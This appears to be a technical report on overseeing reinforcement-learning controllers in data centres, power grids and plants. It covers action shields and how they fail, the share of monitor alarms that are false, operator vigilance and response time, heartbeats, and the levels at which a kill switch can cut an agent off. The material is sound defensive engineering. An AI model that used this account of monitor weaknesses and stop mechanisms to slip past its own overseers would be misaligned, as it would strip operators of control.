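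Whether this system counts as RL is debatable, though the safeguards would work the same way if it didn't. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out until a public first-hand source establishes that the controller used RL rather than predictive control, in which a program predicts the results of possible actions and picks the best. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, write that their core RL algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. But their agent also picks actions by predicting their results, and it looks only 15 minutes ahead, so the two categories overlap.

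### Later trials on real buildings

Luo and colleagues adapted Google's method to commercial buildings, where demand varies more and the agent must coordinate several chillers. For each decision, the agent generated about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and removed those that failed the μ + ασ test. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it instead tried a promising combination for which the networks' predictions differed, to learn more. Because the team retrained the networks every day, the shield had to limit an agent whose policy kept changing while it experimented on occupied buildings.

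The agent could take control only after the building system's operator flipped a switch. It lost control automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or if it produced no action.

The team alternated days between the two controllers, so its savings of 9% and 13% are more reliable than Google's figures. The savings may not hold all year, because the trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons. The agent saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was running near its maximum and left little to optimise.

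Other companies have since used RL in data centres. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes an agent, trained in a simulator, that adjusts how much air enters the halls. In one pilot region, it cut supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. Meta's *Closed loop cooling explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres. It describes RL as helping to "inform" the design and operation of cooling, which leaves open how much the agents do without approval.

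*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the agent behind the 14–21% savings in a working data centre, which was trained on stored operating data. The agent broke no safety or operating constraint in 2,000 hours of experiments. By the 3/n rule, this excludes violation rates above about one in 670 hours, or one every four weeks. That is a good result for a trial, but it falls far short of showing the reliability a data centre needs over several years.

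### Two shields tested in simulation

Power systems are harder to protect than cooling systems because an overload can spread within minutes. The two main studies from 2026 used only simulations.

Malik trained agents on a 14-substation grid in Grid2Op. In the redesigned agent, a learned policy chose from a short list of switching actions, which according to the paper's appendix contained only doing nothing and disconnecting a single line. If an action would load a line above 98% of its limit, the one-step shield rejected it and the agent did nothing instead. Malik then moved the agents to a much larger grid without retraining them.

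| Test and agent | Steps survived, of 200 | Average peak line loading | Rejected actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, forced outage: plain RL | 50 | 121% | No shield |
| Small grid, forced outage: plain RL with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Small grid, forced outage: redesigned agent with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid: plain RL | 200 | 88% | No shield |
| Large grid: shield without a trained policy | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
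| Large grid: redesigned agent without shield | 200 | 98% | No shield |
| Large grid: redesigned agent with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After an outage, the shield intervened only once in every four runs of the redesigned agent, so most of the agent's advantage probably came from its own choices. Running the agent without the shield would have settled the question, but Malik did not do so in this test.

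The results for the large grid are much less informative, because every agent survived all 200 steps, which is less than 17 hours at five minutes a step. The shield lowered the redesigned agent's peak loading from 98% to 87%, but the plain agent did almost as well without a shield.

Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2026) worked with the research institute of the utility Hydro-Québec to develop a more elaborate shield, described in *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*. Their simulated microgrid, a small power system with no connection to the main grid, supplies a village from a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators. The demand and wind data come from a year of records from real microgrids.

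Each minute the agent decides whether to start or stop a generator and how much power the battery should absorb or release. Each device has its own shield. The battery's shield normally keeps the charge between 10% and 90%, while a generator's shield stops the agent from switching it off within 30 minutes of starting. Another shield coordinates the two generators, and a top-level shield keeps supply equal to demand. This division lets engineers check each shield against a few constraints at a time.

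The hardest actions to prevent are those that are safe now but can leave no safe option later. A generator takes five minutes to cool down after stopping and three to warm up again, so it can be unavailable for eight minutes. Suppose the village needs 500 kW, the wind supplies 200 kW and the battery has no usable charge. The agent could stop one generator, because the other can supply the remaining 300 kW. If the wind then stopped within five minutes, the running generator could supply at most 440 kW, even with its emergency reserve, and the village would be 60 kW short.

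To prevent this, the top shield simulates the next nine minutes before it accepts a command. It assumes that demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates in the historical records. If supply would fall short, the shield substitutes the most similar command from which the system can recover.

The team trained ten agents from different random starting points and tested them on 100 simulated days. On average, the agents used 24% less fuel than a rule that industry currently uses, with similar battery wear, and broke no constraints. Agents trained with a penalty for shortages instead of the nine-minute check used more fuel and still sometimes left the village short. Another method, which automatically adjusts the penalties during training, avoided shortages but also used more fuel than the shielded agents. An agent that chose actions at random behind the full shield performed badly, because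 the shield only blocks harmful actions and doesn't help the agent choose well among the rest.

These comparisons strongly support checking actions rather than relying on penalties alone, but they don't establish that the shield would work in a real village. The shield received the exact state of every simulated device, so the tests could not show the effect of a faulty reading. The test days also came from the same year of records as the training data, and only from February to November, which leaves out two winter months.

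### Checking learning agents on cloud servers

A cloud provider often cannot predict the effect of an action because it cannot see inside its customers' programs. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft framework for such cases, designed for small management programs that run on every server and learn while customers are using the machine. The team counted 77 types of management program on Microsoft's cloud and estimated that 35% could benefit from learning.

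SOL divides each agent into a model, which learns and makes predictions, and an actuator, which changes the server's settings. They run separately, so the actuator can keep working if the model hangs. SOL discards implausible readings before the model learns from them. It regularly tests the model's accuracy and substitutes a cautious default if the results are poor. Every prediction has an expiry time, and the actuator takes a safe action if no fresh one arrives. The actuator also watches for signs of harm to customers or the server, and stops the agent's changes if it detects any. Developers must supply a clean-up function that engineers can run at any time to stop the agent and restore the server's normal settings, without knowing how the agent works.

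One of the test agents used Q-learning, a simple form of RL, to decide each second whether to run a processor faster than normal. The higher speed helps some programs but wastes power on others. The team deliberately broke the model so that it always chose the highest speed. On a program that spends its time waiting for the disk, power use rose by 268% without the accuracy check and by 18% with it. Part of that 18% probably comes from the random speeds the agent keeps trying in order to learn. In another test, the team delayed the model by 30 seconds just as a program became idle. Power use rose by 36% with an actuator that waited for the prediction, but by only 3% with SOL's, which stopped waiting after five seconds.

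These figures come from a single real server, with faults that the team chose. Because SOL checks results instead of predicted effects, some harm occurs before the agent stops. Wasting electricity for a few seconds is acceptable, but overloading a power line for that long may not be. SOL's approach therefore suits reversible actions that can do little harm, and a plant can use it behind a predictive shield to catch harm that the shield fails to predict.

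### How limits and shields fail

A shield that relies on a wrong model can approve a harmful action, especially if the agent uses the same model. In one building, the thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The agent of Luo and colleagues learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main pipe to exactly 45 °F. If a technician corrected the chiller's faulty thermometer, the same setting would send out water at 47 °F, but the agent's networks would still predict 45 °F until they had learned from new readings. The filter uses the same networks, so it would approve the setting. A separate model, or a simple rule tied to another thermometer, would be much less likely to have the same error.

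A shield also cannot enforce a constraint that nobody wrote down. In the microgrid, the second generator may run only if the first is already on, because the existing controller relies on this order and may have to take over. An outside engineer could easily have left this rule out, since it doesn't come from the physics of the generators, and nobody would have noticed until the old controller was needed. Constraints can also be too coarse. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes a cooling method that checks temperatures at individual racks of computers, whereas earlier methods assumed a uniform temperature. A limit on the room's average temperature would let one rack overheat while the others stayed cool.

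Sometimes no safe action exists. In Malik's outage test, the peak loading averaged 114% even with a shield that was supposed to reject anything above 98%. The loss of the line had probably already overloaded its neighbours, and the shield's only substitute action was to do nothing, which could not relieve them. Luo and colleagues returned control to the building's old rules whenever no action passed, which is sensible if those rules can handle the situation. For a grid or a hall that is already outside its limits, engineers need to rank the constraints beforehand so that the shield can choose the least harmful action. In the data centre, for example, it could exceed the limit on electricity use rather than let the machines overheat.

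Excessive caution makes an agent useless in a way that is harder to notice. In the cooling example, each degree of warming saves the same amount of energy, so a shield that requires a 3 °C margin below 26 °C gives up half the saving possible from warming the hall from 20 to 26 °C. The μ + ασ test can also remain too cautious, because it keeps rejecting unfamiliar actions and the networks never get the data that would bring their predictions into agreement.

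Engineers can detect this by counting interventions. Malik's shield rejected about 15% of the plain agent's actions after an outage, which suggests a poor match between the policy and the constraints. In the trial by Luo and colleagues, the old controller was taking actions that the agent would have chosen if its constraints had allowed them, so the team relaxed those constraints. Penalizing the agent for triggering the shield is a poor remedy. When Nekoei and colleagues tried it in training, the agent became more conservative and kept generators running longer. Without the penalty, however, an agent may come to depend on its shield, so engineers should never switch the shield off without testing the agent again.

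Individually safe steps can still add up to harm. With random actions passed through Malik's shield, the small grid lasted an average of only 102 of 200 steps in tests without forced outages. Looking further ahead helps, but some effects build up over days. For example, each microgrid generator may run at its nominal 400 kW but must average no more than 70% of that over 48 hours of operation. After about 27 hours at 400 kW, it could comply only by running at its 120 kW minimum for the remaining 21 hours. A shield that looks nine minutes ahead needs to keep a running total of the generator's output to enforce such a limit.

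Several agents can also cause harm together. If fifty halls on one site each start an extra chiller in the same five minutes, the site's electricity supply may overload even though every hall is within its own limits. The shields in the halls cannot prevent this, because each has readings from only one hall. The site needs another check above them that limits total power and can make some halls wait.

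## Giving people a workable role in oversight

Shields and site-wide limits stop many harmful actions, but they don't determine what control-room staff should do. Staff can approve each action before it takes effect, watch the agent and veto actions they disagree with, or set limits in advance and review the results. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act allows more than one of these arrangements, so plants will usually have to choose. The choice depends on how quickly damage can occur, how many decisions the agent makes, and how well people stay alert and practised while the agent does most of the work.

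### Time to notice, understand, decide and act

Suppose damage will occur D minutes after a problem first appears, and the remedy needs e minutes to take effect. A person can prevent the damage only if

n + u + d + a ≤ D − e

Here n, u, d and a are the minutes the person needs to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The right-hand side is the time left until what grid operators call the last time to decide.

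In the earlier data centre example, the machines overheat five minutes after a chiller fails in a hall at 22 °C, so D is five minutes. If the other chillers need one minute to respond to a command for full power, a person has four minutes to give it. An operator who notices the alarm after one minute, spends two minutes finding out which chiller has failed, and takes half a minute to decide and another half to enter the command will only just succeed. If the only remedy is a standby chiller that takes ten minutes to start, nobody can act in time after the failure. People can still prevent the damage by deciding beforehand, for example by requiring a spare chiller to run on hot days.

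Understanding what is happening is often the hardest part of an intervention to speed up. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks this preparation and must act on very little information. Bainbridge considers manual shutdown usable if the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, a plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build the plant.

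The choice between requiring approval and allowing a veto also depends on whether doing nothing is safe. If nobody answers, a proposal that needs approval has no effect, while one that can be vetoed goes ahead. Approval is the better default when the cooling agent proposes a warmer room, because doing nothing is safe. If an agent proposes to relieve an overloaded power line, a veto may be safer, since the line may disconnect while the proposal waits for approval.

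AI4REALNET, the European project in which Mussi and colleagues work, compared decisions like these in a workshop with grid, rail and air traffic organisations. In its air traffic case, an AI system proposes when to split or merge sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers manage. Supervisors have an hour or two to plan for a scheduled military exercise but only minutes if a controller falls ill, so the same system might need approval in one situation and a veto in the other.

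Railways can allow more automation because their signalling is independent of the system that reschedules trains. A bad rescheduling decision can delay passengers across the network, but the signals still keep the trains apart. The table applies these considerations to five decisions.

| Decision | Time for a person to respond | Result of an error | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing airspace sectors for a planned exercise | One to two hours | Controllers have too much traffic to handle | Approve each plan |
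| Reconnecting a grid after a blackout | Minutes to hours | Possibly a second blackout | Approve each step |
| Rescheduling trains after a breakdown | Minutes | Delays, while signals prevent collisions | Watch with a veto, or set priorities in advance |
| Raising a cooling target by 0.5 °C | Several five-minute steps | A slightly warmer room | Watch with a veto |
| Correcting a grid voltage that is rising fast | Seconds | Power stations disconnect | Set limits in advance |

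### A grid collapse in under 90 seconds

The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how little time people can have to intervene. Investigators traced it to problems such as poor voltage control and did not implicate RL, so only its speed is relevant here. The timeline draws on a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, titled *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), with further details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

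| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points on the grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, so their generators no longer turn in step with it |
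| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Only 22 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the loss of synchronism. An operator who noticed the disconnection within five seconds would have had 17 seconds to understand it, choose a remedy and carry it out.

Operators had a suitable remedy in shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage when connected to the grid. At 12:32 Spain had about 58% of its reactor capacity connected, but staff switched the reactors manually and could not connect the rest in time. The panel recommends automatic switching. An agent that decides every five minutes would also have been too slow, with only a 28% chance of making even one decision in the 84 seconds between the first voltage rise and the loss of the last link.

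Fast automation also has to be designed for the type of fault that occurs. According to Power Magazine, emergency systems that disconnect customers to save the grid worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, not for a rapid rise in voltage.

People had more time earlier, between 12:03 and 12:22, when the grid went through two periods of oscillation in which power and voltage swung back and forth. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage. An advisory agent could help at that stage if it showed the side effects of each option. Operators could also decide then how much reactor capacity to keep ready for automatic use.

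### How many approvals fit into a day

Even when an operator has enough time to review each decision, there may be too many decisions to review. At one minute each, approving the cooling agent's 288 decisions a day takes 4.8 hours for one plant and 48 hours for ten, which would require two people approving proposals nonstop, day and night.

A single approver for ten plants would quickly fall behind. If all ten proposals arrive together, the approver finishes five before the next ten arrive. The backlog grows by 60 proposals an hour, and the approver is soon judging actions based on out-of-date readings.

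Approvals for one plant take only a fifth of the operator's time, but they interrupt every five minutes and never leave more than four minutes for other work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to their workload. Operators can avoid that extra work by trusting the agent. If they spend two seconds on each proposal, a day's approvals take less than ten minutes but no longer provide a real check.

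A better solution is for the operator to approve a range at the start of each hour, such as 21 to 23 °C, within which the agent chooses its own set-points. This requires 24 approvals a day. Spending three minutes on each would take 72 minutes a day and give the operator time to consider the weather forecast and any maintenance work.

The agent could also ask only about unusual actions. If one decision in 50 is unusual, ten plants produce about 58 requests a day. Spending five minutes on each would take the operator about 4.8 hours, the same as spending one minute on every decision at a single plant. This works only if a program can reliably pick out the decisions that need attention.

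### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 decision in 1,000 is bad, and that a monitor catches 95% of bad decisions but also flags 5% of good ones. Out of 100,000 decisions, 100 are bad and 99,900 are good. The monitor flags 95 of the bad ones and 4,995 of the good ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are real. The general formula for the share of real alarms is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

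Here p is the share of decisions that are bad, s is the share of bad decisions the monitor catches, and f is the share of good decisions it flags.

At one plant, this monitor produces about 15 alarms a day, with a real one every three or four days. An operator who dismisses every alarm without looking will be right 98% of the time. Investigating each alarm for two minutes takes half an hour a day, nearly all of it spent on decisions that were fine. Operators then have good reason to investigate less carefully. The monitor flags 95% of bad decisions, but if the operator wrongly dismisses half of the real alarms, the plant stops only 47.5% of bad decisions.

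The table shows how changes to the monitor or the agent affect the alarms at one plant.

| Arrangement | Bad decisions caught | Good decisions flagged | Alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 95% | 5% | 14.7 | 1.9% |
| Monitor that catches every bad decision | 100% | 5% | 14.7 | 2.0% |
| Monitor with far fewer false alarms | 95% | 0.1% | 0.6 | 49% |
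| Two independent monitors that must agree | 90% | 0.25% | 1.0 | 27% |
| Original monitor, agent wrong once in 10,000 decisions | 95% | 5% | 14.4 | 0.2% |

Reducing false alarms makes the alarms much more credible, while catching more bad decisions barely helps. Requiring two monitors to agree cuts the alarms to about one a day, but raises the share of bad decisions that neither the monitors nor the operator will stop from 5% to almost 10%. The calculation assumes that the monitors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same thermometers.

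Improving the agent makes a larger share of the monitor's alarms false. When bad decisions become ten times rarer, the operator still gets about 14 alarms a day, but only one in 500 is real. Engineers should therefore readjust the monitor whenever a new version of the agent makes fewer mistakes.

### An hour without alarms

Without alarms, people are poor at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites experiments published by Mackworth in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the routine watching, which raises the question of who will notice if the alarms stop working.

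This happened at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, on 14 August 2003, before a blackout that spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation, reports that the company's alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14. The control system still collected mostly valid readings, but operators relied on alarms to know which readings to check. They did not know the alarms had failed, so they took the silence to mean that the grid was in order.

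At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, phoned about a high-voltage line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Three high-voltage lines then failed at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41 after touching overgrown trees. Other callers also reported trouble, but the operators did not connect the reports.

The company's computer staff knew servers were failing because the system had paged them automatically. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, but did not ask the control room whether the alarms had returned. A control room operator first told them about the alarm problem at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. For part of that time, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds to refresh, and several chart recorders drew flat lines. The investigators found no sign that any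 operator had noticed the charts.

FirstEnergy's operators had far more time than those in Spain. In the inequality above, D was more than an hour, but n was nearly as long. Their case shows that operators can be present and qualified, with working controls, and still not provide effective oversight. It involved no learning agent, and a single accident cannot show how often people miss such failures.

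The software was only part of the cause. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the organisation responsible for North American grid reliability standards, attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. FirstEnergy had not cut back the trees, and after losing a line or a power station it did not routinely check whether the grid could withstand another loss. A better alarm system would not have corrected either failing.

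### What automation does to attention and skill

People also check a machine less when it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments by Parasuraman and Manzey, combines research on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automatic system too little. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. The review finds that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice or training does not eliminate them.

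Together with Mackworth's result, this makes the job of watching an agent hard to design. Operators will lose concentration within half an hour if they have nothing else to do, but will neglect the agent if they have plenty of other work. Telling them to be more careful is unlikely to fix either problem. They need a share of the work that makes them examine the state of the plant as they do it.

Operators also lose skill when they stop using it. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. After months of watching automation, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. This is a problem because operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

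Operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust the column's valves roughly 96 times a day. An agent now does this, so they get less practice, but they are still the fallback if it fails. Yokogawa and ENEOS have not published measurements of how well the operators can still adjust the valves themselves. Those who learned before 2022 have years of experience, but new recruits may never have controlled the column for a whole shift. Bainbridge warned of the same problem in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring the first generation of automated plants.

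A capable controller can also delay when people take over. If a cooling pump wears out, the agent may run the other pumps harder and keep the room at its normal temperature. The operator sees nothing unusual until the other pumps reach their limits, and then has to take over a plant with no spare capacity. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems monitor their controls for unusual movements, as well as monitoring the results. In the data centre, an alarm on rising pump speed could warn the operator days before the temperature changed.

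Mussi and colleagues raise similar concerns in recent work with grid operators. They argue that passive supervision reduces vigilance and skill and increases fatigue, and that current AI decision aids often add to monotonous monitoring. They draw on earlier human factors research and discussions with operating companies, but report no new experiment on operators' performance.

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports on a questionnaire that drew 15 responses from Nordic grid operators. The operators considered automation essential because variable wind and solar generation requires more active balancing. They also worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need, and past experience with too many tools and outdated systems made them hesitant. Fifteen responses are too few to establish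 how common these concerns are, and a survey of attitudes does not show how many bad proposals an operator would catch.

A plant that wants such a figure will have to measure it. Its engineers could mix known bad proposals with the agent's real ones and count how many the operators refuse. Bainbridge cautions against artificially raising a computer's failure rate in normal operation, because operators would stop trusting it. A simulator avoids this problem, though operators who expect a test will probably be more alert than usual. Recording real refusals and near misses during normal work would help show how large that effect is.

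### Alarms, explanations and choices

The 2003 blackout is a strong reason to monitor the alarm system itself. The agent's computer could send a test signal every minute to a separate buzzer, which sounds if the signal fails to arrive. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force wanted regulators to consider requiring control rooms to have a large map display or equivalent whose data bypasses the main control system. It also wanted FirstEnergy's computer staff to get the operators' consent before changing anything that affected their monitoring tools. These measures are cheap compared with a blackout, and they address failures that have occurred. Nobody has tested them in a controlled trial with RL agents.

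The evidence for explanations is weaker. Mussi and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which gives the reasons for something the system did, from transparency, which shows what it is doing now. An operator who has to intervene mainly needs to know the system's current plan, the goal of that plan and which limits the system is close to. But Mussi and colleagues acknowledge there is little evidence on how transparency affects response time, workload or situational awareness.

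Explanations also take time to read. An extra 30 seconds for each of 288 decisions adds 2.4 hours to a day's approvals. Showing a short reason first and more detail on request can reduce this time, and some exploratory studies support the approach. Mussi and colleagues also want operators to be able to test alternatives, because a simple explanation still requires them to trust the system. A grid operator might simulate keeping a line closed and find a problem that the agent's explanation left out.

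Operators may also think more carefully if the agent offers several options instead of one. AI4REALNET is developing a prototype screen with four panels showing the state of the network, a timeline, alerts and recommendations. In one example, one line is overloaded and another is at risk. The screen shows two recommended options, changing the connections at a substation or reducing a generator's output by 3 MW, with the expected effect of each. The operator has to compare them and may know something that favours one, such as a repair crew working at the substation.

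Mussi and colleagues do not report whether operators make better decisions with this screen. Comparing options takes time, so the method suits a congestion forecast for this afternoon better than an overload that will disconnect a line in three minutes. It would help if the screen showed the deadline for choosing each option. Two options may look equally good at 14:00, but one that needs 40 minutes to take effect may no longer be available at 14:10.

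The project is also considering assistants that estimate an operator's stress from physiological measurements and adapt the information on the screen. Removing minor alerts could help during an emergency, but if the estimate is wrong, the assistant could hide a critical reading. The researchers envisage the display adapting without operators consciously noticing, but operators should at least be able to see that the assistant has hidden something and restore the full display.

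### Practice and active control

Mussi and colleagues propose keeping operators active by making them "directors" who give instructions to one or more agents. For example, a grid operator might tell an agent to keep every line in one region below 85% of its limit until a storm has passed. The agent would work out the individual switching actions, and the operator would revise the instruction as the storm moved. The operator would make far fewer decisions than if they had to approve every action, but would still need to follow the state of the grid. The proposal fits research on vigilance, but still needs a trial comparing directors with ordinary supervisors.

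Operators who actively direct the agent can still lose the manual skill that a fallback requires. Bainbridge suggests letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impractical. At Yokkaichi, one hour of manual control in each eight-hour shift would allow about four rounds of valve adjustments. The plant would lose roughly an eighth of the agent's savings, reducing the 40% cut in steam to about 35%. A plant might accept that loss, or ask each operator to do one such hour a week.

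Operators cannot rehearse some emergencies on the live system, because nobody would overload a power line for training. After the 2003 blackout, NERC required at least five days of training and drills, using realistic simulations of emergencies, for everyone responsible for operating or monitoring the main grid in real time. An equivalent course for a plant with an RL agent should include false readings, a frozen screen and an agent that fails while compensating for a worn pump. Bainbridge argues that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined. Operators of the most reliable automation get the least practice from daily work, so they may need the largest training budget.

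### Authority to stop without penalty

An operator who recognises an emergency may still hesitate to act. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the 2003 blackout would not have spread beyond northern Ohio if operators had disconnected enough customers in time. The decision is hard because it means deliberately cutting off homes and businesses to prevent a larger blackout that may never happen. The task force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they disconnect customers under approved guidelines. It also asked regulators to declare publicly that doing so is not a sign of operator failure.

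NERC also ordered FirstEnergy to be able to reduce demand in the Cleveland and Akron area by 1,500 MW within ten minutes of an instruction. Operators need both legal protection and working controls, because they can't act without the controls and may be afraid to use them without the protection.

The same applies to RL agents. During the Yokkaichi trial, operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the agent, even though they already had that ability. A five-minute call would use up all the time available after the chiller failure described above. The plant's written rules should state that the operator on duty may stop the agent without asking anyone, and that an unnecessary stop made in good faith will not count against them.

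Operators can also stop an agent too often. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. Punishing operators for this would also discourage necessary stops. Managers would learn more by recording the reason for each stop and looking for patterns. If most stops follow the same unfamiliar valve movement, the agent may need a new limit, or the operators may need to see why the movement is safe. If operators switch to manual because they are bored or afraid of losing their skill, scheduled periods of manual control would be better than taking the switch away.

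## Building a kill switch and a safe fallback

An operator who is free to stop an agent still needs a switch that works and a plant that can run without the agent. Engineers have to decide what the switch disconnects, who or what triggers it, what takes over, how staff can confirm that the agent has stopped, and how to reconnect the agent.

### What the switch cuts

In their November 2026 guide for policymakers, Feldgoise and colleagues sort AI kill switches by intervention level, from the hardware and buildings an AI system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", who has the technical means to carry out the stop and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The table applies this idea to the data centre's cooling agent.

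| What the switch cuts | Who can usually do it | What keeps running | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands: the local controller ignores the agent's set-points | Control-room operator | The agent's program and all the cooling equipment | Fails if an intruder controls the local controller |
| Credentials: the agent's account loses its right to write | IT staff | The agent's program and the cooling | A session that is already open may last until it expires |
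| Process: the agent's program ends | Whoever runs the server, perhaps the vendor | The cooling | Other software may restart the program automatically |
| Network: the link between agent and plant | Network staff | The agent and the cooling, separately | Staff may lose remote monitoring as well |
| Power: the agent's computer | Building staff | Anything on a separate supply | May shut down control loops that share the computer |

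For most plants, the best kill switch cuts off the agent's commands. Engineers can put a selector in the local controller that receives set-points from both the agent and the fallback controller and passes only one to the equipment. An operator stops the agent by switching the selector to the fallback controller. The agent can keep calculating without affecting the equipment, and engineers can still read its logs to find out what went wrong. This also works when the agent runs in the same field controller as the ordinary PID loops, as Yokogawa's agents can, because the loops never lose power. The operator's switch in the trial by Luo and colleagues worked in a similar way.

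If an intruder has taken over the agent, a selector may not be enough, because the intruder could use the agent's credentials to reach other equipment. Staff then also need to revoke those credentials and disconnect the agent from the network.

Operators can shut down one part of a system in an emergency only if someone has built a way to do so beforehand. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company could not check users' nationality at scale, so the order became in effect a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). A plant would have the same problem if it could stop one hall's agent only by shutting down the server that runs the agents for all fifty halls.

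### Emergency stops in industry

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the robot maker Universal Robots summarises in *Stop Categories*. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest in a controlled way but leaves the power on.

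Stopping a robot arm faster means less control over its movement. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as possible, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop the arm stays on its path. Both are suitable for dangerous situations, but the sensor manufacturer wenglor's *Stop Category* restricts category 2 to changes of operating mode.

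Removing an agent from a plant is most like category 2, since the power stays on, but the equipment keeps running. If a technician's sleeve catches in a pump, removing the agent won't help, because the fallback keeps the pump turning. The pump needs its own emergency stop, and the two buttons need clearly different labels.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode and creates no additional risks. It exempts machines on which such a stop would not reduce the risk. The stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them, which is a sensible principle for agents too. Machines with "self-evolving" control logic must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. A data centre's control software may not count as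 a machine under the Regulation, but a buyer could copy these requirements into a contract.

### Who or what triggers it

Officials with legal powers can order a stop, but a person on site or an automatic device can also trigger one. The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops to be clearly visible and quickly accessible. For a person stopping an agent, this could mean a button on the control-room desk that works without a login, so that an operator with four minutes to save a hall doesn't lose time entering a password.

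Emergency stop buttons usually interrupt a circuit that always carries current, so a broken wire also stops the machine. If the circuit carried current only when someone pressed the button, a broken wire would disable the stop without anyone noticing.

Refineries and chemical plants also have safety instrumented systems, which Feldgoise and colleagues give as an established example of an automatic kill switch. These systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. They normally have their own sensors, logic, and valves or breakers, so that a fault in the ordinary control system cannot disable them. An RL agent should not be able to write to such a system or change its limits. In the data centre, the equivalent might be a separate set of thermometers wired to a relay that, at 26 °C, disconnects the agent and starts every available chiller.

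The temperature may stay normal for a while after the agent crashes, so the controller needs another way to detect the crash. The usual method is a heartbeat, a short signal that the agent sends at regular intervals. If the signals stop, the controller switches to the fallback.

The engineers have to choose how many missed signals count as a failure. Suppose the agent sends a signal every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, and the network loses 1% of them at random. If the controller stopped the agent after a single miss, it would stop a healthy agent about 86 times a day. If it waits for four misses in a row, the expected number of false stops is 8,640 × 0.01⁴ a day, or about one in 32 years, and it detects a crash within 40 seconds of the last signal. Real networks tend to lose signals in bursts, so the true rate of false stops would be higher.

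A heartbeat shows only that a program is still running. If a separate part of the software sends it, the signal may continue after the part that makes decisions has hung. Each signal should therefore include the time of the agent's last completed decision. An agent that makes bad decisions on schedule will still send a normal heartbeat, so the plant also needs temperature limits.

### Why off is often not a safe state

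Unlike a saw, a data centre hall, power grid or waterworks does not become safe when it is switched off, because heat keeps building up, customers keep drawing power, and tanks keep emptying. An incident in the Netherlands shows that losing a controller can do more damage than losing power.

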